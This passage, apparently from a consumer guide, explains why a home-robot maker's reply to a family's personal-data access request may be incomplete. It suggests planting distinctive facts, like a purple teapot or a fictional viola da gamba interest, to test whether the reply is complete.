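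A search under Ben's account could miss notes filed under Anna's name, and a search of the servers could miss files stored only on the robot. The company may have withheld recordings to protect other people, or sent a face template as a list of numbers without saying what they are. The copy is also unlikely to include data absorbed into a model's weights during training, although the European Data Protection Board said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data can't always be considered anonymous.

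The family can check the company's reply against the facts it planted earlier. If the robot can still describe the purple teapot but the manufacturer's copy doesn't mention it, the record may be in a file the company didn't search or on the robot itself. A planted fact about a person, such as Clara's invented interest in the viola da gamba, is a better test, because the company could fairly argue that a teapot isn't anyone's personal data. If that interest is missing from Clara's copy and the company can't explain why, she can complain to her national data protection authority, which can order the company to hand over what it left out.
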